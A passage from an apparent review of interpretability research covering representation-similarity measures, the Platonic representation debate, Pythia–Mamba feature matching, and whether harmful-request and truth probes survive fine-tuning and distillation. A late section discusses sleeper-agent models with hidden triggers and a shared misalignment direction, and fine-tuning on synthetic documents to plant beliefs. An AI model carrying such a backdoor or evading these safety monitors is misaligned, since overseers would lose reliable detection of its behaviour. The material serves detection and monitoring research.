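where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the size of the numbers. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by k, and averages over the inputs.

Suppose that two models represent six words with a single number each.

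| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| car | 10 | 20 |
| van | 11 | 21 |
| rose | 20 | 10 |
| lily | 21 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. With one number per word, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns. It is only 0.25 here because vehicles and flowers have swapped places.

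Neither measure shows whether a probe that works on one model will work on another. A threshold of 15 separates the vehicles from everything else in model B, but no single threshold can do this in model A, where the vehicles fall between the other items. This is true even though every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

Stretching activations along one axis can change which inputs are neighbours and lower CKA, even though a converted probe still works perfectly because the stretch is an invertible linear map. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *From Plato to Aristotle* with a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses data and reconstructs it. All its best solutions for the same data differ only by invertible linear maps. Yet when they trained it by plain gradient descent in the limit of unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of runs met their standards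 for similar neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. Low similarity between two models can therefore come from a training detail that does not affect what a linear probe can read.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used similarity measures to argue that AI models' representations are converging. They surveyed earlier evidence that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. They also compared vision models with language models and found that as both get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar. They tested this mainly with image–caption pairs, checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the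 language model.

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that the models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. They define reality as the joint distribution of the events in the world that generate the data. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" have the same kind of cause. A model trained on images should therefore relate the photograph to other images much as a model trained on text relates the sentence to other sentences, if both models capture the causes well.

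Such convergence would help people who build transparency tools, especially if they could easily find the map between two models. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work by Jha and colleagues, who translated between the embedding spaces of different models without any matched examples. This requires the two spaces to share much of their geometry, not only a few neighbours. Jha and colleagues call this idea the strong Platonic representation hypothesis.

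### Similarity that arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two effects, unrelated to what models learned, that can make large models look similar. Both effects become stronger as models grow.

Wide models have more numbers per activation. When the number of dimensions is large compared with the number of test inputs, even unrelated sets of activations have a CKA well above zero. If a researcher shuffles the inputs of one model at random, the average CKA is

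√(d_A d_B) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and 50 effective dimensions in each model, chance alone gives about 0.05. With 400 in each, it gives 0.39. In the six-word example, chance gives 0.2, so the CKA of 0.25 is barely evidence of anything. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(m − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is about 0.01.

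Because researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. There are 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation:

1. Compute the highest score over all pairs of layers for the correctly matched images and captions.
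2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold c that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below c.

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

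They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs as Huh and colleagues had. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

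The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours. Their figures don't rule out the stronger form, because a correlation of 0.45 is much lower than 0.86 but isn't zero.

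### Whether the correction removes real convergence

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can erase a genuine trend in CKA, because the highest real score and the highest chance score can come from different layers.

| | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: chance | Late layer: score | Late layer: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Large model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

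The highest score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and comes from the middle layer, where chance is low for both models. But shuffling produces the highest chance score in the late layer. If the threshold is close to that score, the corrected score falls from (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 to (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.14. If the researcher corrects the middle layer by itself, its corrected score rises from 0.26 to 0.37.

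Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After the correction, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the model, the CKA trend kept its direction after the correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

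This is a good argument against treating the lost trend as evidence of no convergence, but it isn't strong evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The researchers also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88.

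Data preparation had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activation values before scaling each activation vector to the same length. With clipping, BLOOMZ's middle layers became more similar to the vision models as BLOOMZ grew, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour-overlap trend had remained after every correction for chance, so its reversal is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one.

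The agreement on neighbours is also small in absolute terms. When Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models with k = 10, the median overlap was 9.1% on 256 images and 0.85% on 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had earlier reported a similar drop on larger test sets. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to scale, because adding images brings each image's ten nearest neighbours closer to it. Two models may both group dogs together but disagree about which spaniels are most alike. Chance overlap fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the models still agreed more than chance would predict, but only coarsely. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, overlap hardly changed as the test set grew. Models with the same design and training data evidently agree in much finer detail than models that only represent the same world.

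### Structure and distance

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. Their result could therefore reflect either whether the measures are local or global, or whether they depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two explanations with a global measure that also ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

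After correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. At τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap 34.9%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%, and the growth with model size had weakened too. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.

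These percentages exaggerate the mismatches. At τ = 0.1, a 10% mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to 39%, so typical mismatches may be modest. The trend flattens with size, which is better evidence that distances aren't converging.

The claim about global structure is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-word example, the two trees share three of their five links, all between nearest neighbours (cat–dog, car–van and rose–lily). The links between groups differ. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links in real vision and language models, so most of the apparent global agreement is local. The remaining links still overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but there was no established trend with model size.

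### Why similarity doesn't settle meaning

All these measures compare models with each other, so they don't establish what the models' representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point against the Platonic hypothesis using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose a state inside a system becomes active whenever the system is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent "dog", in which case it misrepresents the horse, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case it is correct both times. The activity is the same either way, so correlation alone can't establish which one the state represents.

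Finding the same pattern of activity in a second system doesn't help decide between the two interpretations, because both fit that system too. Landau and Keren draw on theories that tie content to function, in which a state represents whatever it must track for the system to succeed at its task. Older versions of these theories rely on evolutionary history, which a neural network lacks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to arise from learning and feedback. On his account, researchers would need to identify the internal state that carries the content, show how it contributes to success and failure at a task, and find which later parts of the system use it.

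One reply is that Huh and colleagues need to claim only that models converge on the same statistics. Landau and Keren accept that this reading avoids most of the problem, but they note that Huh and colleagues also link their hypothesis to a realist view of science, in which successful theories gradually reveal what the world is like.

The objection applies to transparency tools even on the modest reading. Two models could share a direction that separates true from false statements in every test, yet in both it could represent what most people would say rather than what is true. A truth probe converted from one model to the other would have the same ambiguity. Patching and steering provide evidence close to what Landau and Keren ask for, since both test what later layers do with a state.

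### Features and circuits in Mamba

The image and language models in the calibration dispute are all transformers, so their similarities may partly reflect a common design. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, Pythia 160M, with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent design with no attention heads. Both models used the same tokenizer and trained on the same text dataset.

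Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. They ran a million tokens of text through the models and recorded how active each feature was on each token. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. This avoids comparing directions, which would be meaningless between models with different coordinates. They repeated the search with two easier comparisons.

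| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of a second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little difference beyond that made by retraining. Most of the shortfall from 1 appears even when the language model stays the same. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba. Matches tended to occur at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the two models.

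The averages overstate the similarity between the models for two reasons. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidate features, which raises the best match's correlation by chance, much as extra layers inflate the highest CKA. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Heap and colleagues showed that autoencoders find such features even in networks with random weights, so two models with the same tokenizer could share them without having learned much in common. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two features in a pair often responded to the same theme but were most active on different examples. A safety monitor would probably depend on these more complex features.

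Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models complete a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", a model should predict "Lovelace". Transformers do this with an induction circuit made of two attention heads. One head records the previous token at each position, so the position of "Lovelace" stores the information that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the other head uses this information to find "Lovelace" and copy it.

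To find Mamba's version of the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its state with values from a text that had a different second word. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the right answer's score the most. At that layer, a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Ada" and "Lovelace" and writes the pair into the state. When "Ada" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "Lovelace". Both architectures thus store a token with its predecessor and look it up later, although Wang and colleagues did not measure how closely the circuits match.

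Mamba stores the pair in its state one token later than a transformer does, at the word after "Lovelace". Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they saw the same delay in an early test on another task. A tool designed for a transformer would look at "Lovelace" itself and could miss the pair, even though Mamba runs much the same algorithm. To adapt the tool to Mamba, a researcher would have to find the new location as well as the new coordinates.

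Wang and colleagues report that the feature comparison gave similar results for RWKV, another recurrent design. Results on simpler tasks are consistent with this, including those from Othello networks of several architectures and from the 2026 probes that decoded parity in both transformers and Mamba models. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from small models. Pythia and Mamba were also trained on the same text, so the comparison can't distinguish what any good language model must learn from what models learn from that particular text.

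## Probes and features carried from one model version to the next

Pythia and Mamba were trained separately, but developers more often replace a model by training its existing weights further, as a chat assistant or on worked reasoning, and releasing the result as a new model. Because the new model starts with the old one's activation space, a probe trained on the old model may work on it unchanged. Whether it does depends on how far the further training moves the activations, and in which directions.

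### A harmful-request probe on eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its stronger model R1 by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with R1.

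The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe ones contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, and the unsafe ones use the same words to ask for something harmful. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. He also computed each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activation of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

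| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: angle | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

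The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC fell by at most 0.011. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The estimates are rough because there were only 450 training prompts, and the uncertainty intervals include losses of up to about 0.045, so Tsatsos claims only that accuracy is similar, not that it is equal.

To see whether distillation had affected safety in particular, he built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them turned about as much as the safety direction did, so distillation seems to turn directions in general.

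The study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tried checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had hardly changed (cosine similarities of at least 0.9998), so Tsatsos couldn't use them to test whether a probe still works after activations change.

### Why a 30-degree turn can leave a probe intact

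Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and the probe reads only x. In the base model, activations average (1, 0) for unsafe prompts and (−1, 0) for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction around each average. The table adds two possible successor models. In both, the safety direction has turned by 30 degrees, and the safe average is still the negative of the unsafe one.

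| Model | Average of unsafe prompts | Distance between the averages | Distance along x | Old probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| First successor | (0.87, 0.50) | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Second successor | (1, 0.58) | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

In the first successor, the line between the two averages has rotated by 30°, but its length is unchanged. The old probe now captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between them, so its AUC falls by 0.03. In the second successor, the prompts differ along x as much as before, and they now differ along y as well. The old probe doesn't measure y, so its AUC stays the same, but a new probe would have a higher AUC of 0.95.

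The real successors resemble the second case in one respect. A new probe trained on each successor scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had scored on the base model. On the distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation the new one found, whereas the angles alone would predict 82% to 86%. That comparison covers only four models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory. He recommends running the old probe on labelled prompts from the successor's inputs, because the angle was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked.

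### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

A probe that detects only alarming words might also keep working after an update, since every version of a model has to represent the words it reads. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, the best text classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

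The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, with a margin of only 0.03 for the Llama model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these benign prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Earlier in 2026, a team led by Cheng Wang (not the Wang who compared Pythia with Mamba) had found that simple word counts identified malicious requests as well as its probes did.

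In the same test, the unchanged probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts on the distilled models. Their AUC on OR-Bench, which depends only on how the prompts rank, had hardly changed. Distillation therefore probably raised the scores of toxic and benign prompts together, which pushes more of them over the threshold without changing their order. An operator who reuses a probe after an update should expect to set the threshold again. New kinds of prompt also call for a new threshold, because one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

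### The same representation with a different answer

Tsatsos measured no behaviour, so his results don't show whether the successors use the information the probe reads in the same way the base models did. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters.

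Laubrock scores both probes and answers by sensitivity,

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Chance is 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and a negative value means that the scores tend to put the texts in the wrong order. To score the answers, he used the difference between the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human", so a model that always answers "human" can still show some sensitivity.

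The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. A classifier based on word frequencies scored higher on the chats, at 1.73, which makes the probes' results less impressive. The models made little use of even these easy cues in their answers, and many of their scores were near or below chance. Post-training lowered those scores in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

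Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A probe could read the truth of these statements perfectly in every base model, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed the problem. The table gives the d′ of the answers in some of the clearest cases. The highest possible value for the negated statements is 4.54.

| Judgment | Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
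|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Whether an old probe still worked depended on where in the prompt it was applied. On the tokens of the text being judged, authorship probes lost an average of at most 0.15 at any depth when transferred between the base and post-trained models. Many probes for the textbook summaries and newspaper segments had the maximum score, which could hide a loss. Scores on the chats were low enough for a loss to show, and the largest loss there was 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

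These results help to explain why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well. He gave the models bare requests without a chat template and averaged the last eight tokens, so his probes also read the text itself. He didn't test probes on the special tokens between a user's message and the assistant's reply. Laubrock reports that Julian Minder and colleagues found much of what chat training adds to be concentrated in those tokens. An old probe is more likely to fail as a lie detector, which has to read close to the answer, than as a monitor for harmful requests, which can read the user's text.

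A probe that still works after post-training may fail on other kinds of text. Laubrock trained authorship probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats in the same model. The probes ranked the chats in reverse (a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma and Qwen models). The features that mark a generated news article evidently differ from those that mark a generated chat message.

### Where post-training makes the difference

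To find out which part of a model causes its answers to change, Laubrock also used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The layers need no conversion because both checkpoints descend from the same weights. He compared base models with versions that had completed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

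On the textbook summaries, weights in the early layers seem to matter for this judgment, which suggests that SFT changed more than the last steps before the answer. The Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. Both hybrids fall outside the range of the two originals, so combining layers from two models has some effects of its own.

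Activation patching narrows down which tokens carry the difference between the models. At layer 16, Laubrock gave the Apertus base model the SFT model's activations for the text, and the base model's score stayed at 0.43. When he instead patched the question and answer cue that follow the text, the score fell to −0.42. The reverse patch raised the SFT model's score from −0.04 to 0.41. This is compatible with the stitching result, because the early layers process the question as well as the text.

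SFT sometimes changed the representation of the text itself. Below layer 14, the text activations carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the SFT model's layer-12 activations for the statement alone gave the OLMo 2 base model 82% of the improvement, while in Apertus the share never exceeded 23%. The OLMo 2 result held when the statement came before the question, so SFT must have changed how that model encodes "not", regardless of the task.

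SFT also changed how truth probes generalise. Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements in each checkpoint and tested it on negated ones. In the two base models, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, as in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. After SFT, they ranked them correctly, with d′ rising from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus. A list of a probe's weaknesses measured on the base model would therefore be wrong for the fine-tuned model.

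The training data may explain the opposite effects. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, and Laubrock found none about authorship. To test this explanation, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. With the judgments, the d′ of the model's answers rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments but fell from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. Probes on the text tokens still transferred almost without loss.

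Laubrock fitted a probe to news in the base model and applied it to the 300 chats. Item by item, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 for a model trained on random labels. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to read out a signal that the base model already represented, and it followed that signal even where it was misleading. The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the readout, but the small run on ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline in authorship judgments, so it's unclear whether the official training made them worse in this way.

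### Feature dictionaries on a fine-tuned model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to a base model can also be run on its successor. In the first tests, in 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. Tsatsos reports that an SAE from the Mistral 7B base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, almost as much as one fitted to the chat model itself (99.01%). But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

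Even when a dictionary reconstructs a new model version's activations well, its feature labels may no longer apply. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examined base and chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. According to Tsatsos's summary, the base dictionaries reconstructed the chat activations only 7% to 8% worse, and the old features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues suggest that tracking this drift may explain the effects of fine-tuning better than searching for entirely new features.

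To measure drift, researchers keep one dictionary fixed and run it on every checkpoint. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the drift of feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f(t) is the feature's average strength over a set of examples at checkpoint t, 0 is the starting model and T the final one. Averages can miss a change of meaning, however. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 2 on 10% of examples before training and 0.5 on 40% of them afterwards. The average is 0.2 both times, so the drift is zero. The paper also tracks the share of examples on which each feature is active, which would catch this case. If the feature instead moved to a different 10% of the examples at the same strength, both numbers would stay the same, and only a look at the tokens themselves would reveal it.

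A fixed dictionary can also exaggerate a change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which fine-tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks, argues that any change in a fixed SAE's output must reflect a real change in the model, since the SAE hasn't adapted. That is true, but the change in the model may be much smaller than the change in the output suggests. If a feature has a threshold of 1, a fall in its strength from 1.02 to 0.98 removes it from the list of active features, although the model's activations have barely moved.

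Sometimes the drift is concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematical reasoning and found that mainly a small subset of its features shifted. A developer could first recheck the labels of the features that shifted most.

Another approach is to fit one dictionary to both models at once. This tool, called a crosscoder, gives each feature a single strength fᵢ but a separate direction in each model:

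x̂_base = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ^base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ^chat + b_chat.

If dᵢ^base is close to zero and dᵢ^chat isn't, the feature belongs only to the chat model. If both are large, the models share the feature, even if the two directions differ. Minder and colleagues used crosscoders in 2025 to find which concepts chat training introduces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* applies crosscoders to reasoning models. It reports that fine-tuning mostly repurposed features the base model already had and suppressed some that only the base model used.

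A shared feature can help someone find the same signal in two model versions, but its label may no longer fit if the feature has been repurposed. As with other sparse dictionaries, a feature that seems unique to one model may also partly reflect the random seed used to train the dictionary.

### Training that changes what a model believes

Ordinary post-training is unlikely to change a model's factual knowledge much, but researchers sometimes change it deliberately by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents that describe an invented world. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how this fine-tuning affects a truth probe. They fitted the probe to the original post-trained model, using 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

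The documents described an AI company, Nexus Research, and one of four unusual behaviours of its assistant. With no system prompt, the probe's AUC on factual statements fell from 0.978 to an average of 0.899 in Qwen3 14B and from 0.982 to 0.939 in Llama 3.3 70B. Both drops are larger than any Tsatsos measured on XSTest, even though the documents covered a narrow subject and his successor models had gone through far more training. The probes and test data differ, so the comparison is loose, but the amount of training is evidently a poor guide to whether a probe will still work afterwards.

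Nutter and colleagues also tried "grafting", in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model. This reduced the damage, and the probe's AUC was 0.949 in Qwen and 0.979 in Llama. Grafting also caused less of another side effect, which they call reality drift. After direct training, the models treated things the documents never mentioned, such as fictional characters and invented companies, as real. The table shows how real two kinds of thing seemed to Qwen, measured by its answers and by the probe.

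| Qwen3 14B | Real things, answers | Real things, probe | Made-up things, answers | Made-up things, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.3% | 76% | 5.7% | 45% |
| Direct training | 91.5% | 60% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Grafting | 90.9% | 67% | 22.8% | 48% |

The gap between real and made-up things shrank under both methods, but for different reasons. Made-up things became far more believable in the model's answers while real ones stayed the same, whereas in the probe's readings real things became less believable and made-up ones hardly moved. If the probe tracked the belief the model expresses, its readings for made-up things should have risen with the answers. The readings all drifted towards the middle instead, which looks more like a weakening signal.

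If an old probe disagrees with the facts after such training, the model's beliefs may have changed, in which case the probe is right about the model, or the probe's direction may no longer track those beliefs. Neutral statements help to tell these apart, because the documents gave Qwen no reason to change its beliefs about cities or translations. The drop in AUC on those statements suggests that at least part of the problem lies with the old direction.

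### Probes carried through pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, but a developer may want one probe that works throughout pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to predict which test questions the model would answer correctly. They then applied the probes unchanged to later checkpoints. A probe from step 200,000 had an average AUC of 0.76 on its own checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one, more than a million steps later. Results for Apertus 8B were similar.

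Each of these probes is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every layer, so the result doesn't show that any single direction lasts through pretraining. Linear probes scored only 0.58 on the checkpoint where Liu and colleagues compared the designs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe mainly learned which questions are hard. When they added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its average score on the questions fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe predicted a much smaller fall, from 0.52 to 0.46, but it still ranked the questions nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.79. Learning difficulty would produce this pattern, since hard questions tend to stay hard from one checkpoint to the next. A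 classifier given only the question's text would test this explanation, as it did for Tsatsos's probes, but the main comparisons don't include one.

### Descendants of one base model and models trained afresh

Models fine-tuned separately from the same base model can share directions. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Tsatsos reports that a direction which exposed the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked in others that had different hidden goals but the same base model, and did not work across base models. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that separate fine-tuning runs of one base model converged on a similar direction for misaligned behaviour.

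A plausible reason is that strengthening an existing direction is easier than building a new one during fine-tuning. If so, two runs that teach related behaviour will tend to strengthen the same direction. But models with a common origin can still use different mechanisms. Hoang Cuong Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that the way a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. If a developer switches methods, a probe for harmful requests may still work while a tool for predicting or steering refusals doesn't.

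None of this supports reusing a probe directly on a model pretrained from new random weights. Such a model has its own coordinates, and if its width also differs, the old probe has the wrong number of coefficients. Suppose both models have a width of 4,096 and the new model's safety direction is effectively random relative to the old one. The typical cosine between the two directions is then about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The old probe would typically capture less than 2% of the separation, compared with 87% after the 30-degree turn in the example of the two successors.

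An outside auditor can't tell from a product name which kind of successor a new version is, so they need to ask the developer or test the old probe on labelled prompts. They can reuse the prompts on any model. Tsatsos trained each of his probes on 450 prompts, so training a new probe takes little work. Replacing a feature dictionary takes much more work, because someone has to train the autoencoder again and check a new set of labels.

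## Reading what a model is about to say

A probe for truth or harm detects only the property it was trained to detect, and training it requires labelled examples. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no labels, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method turns the activation at any layer and token of a Claude model into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, next or later. The researchers also claim that the directions behind these words act as a shared store for the model's silent reasoning. If so, a frontier model has an internal state that people can read in a fixed vocabulary.

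### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, compares a middle-layer activation directly with the model's output vectors. This assumes that the middle and last layers use the same coordinates, and in earlier layers the readings turn into noise. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts the activation first:

1. Compute how a small change in the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and token t would change the final-layer activation at that token and at every later token t′. A matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect.
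2. Average the Jacobians over tokens and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].
3. To read an activation from that layer, multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's usual normalisation, and score the result against the output vectors, which are the rows of a matrix W_U: lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output "spider" at some point.

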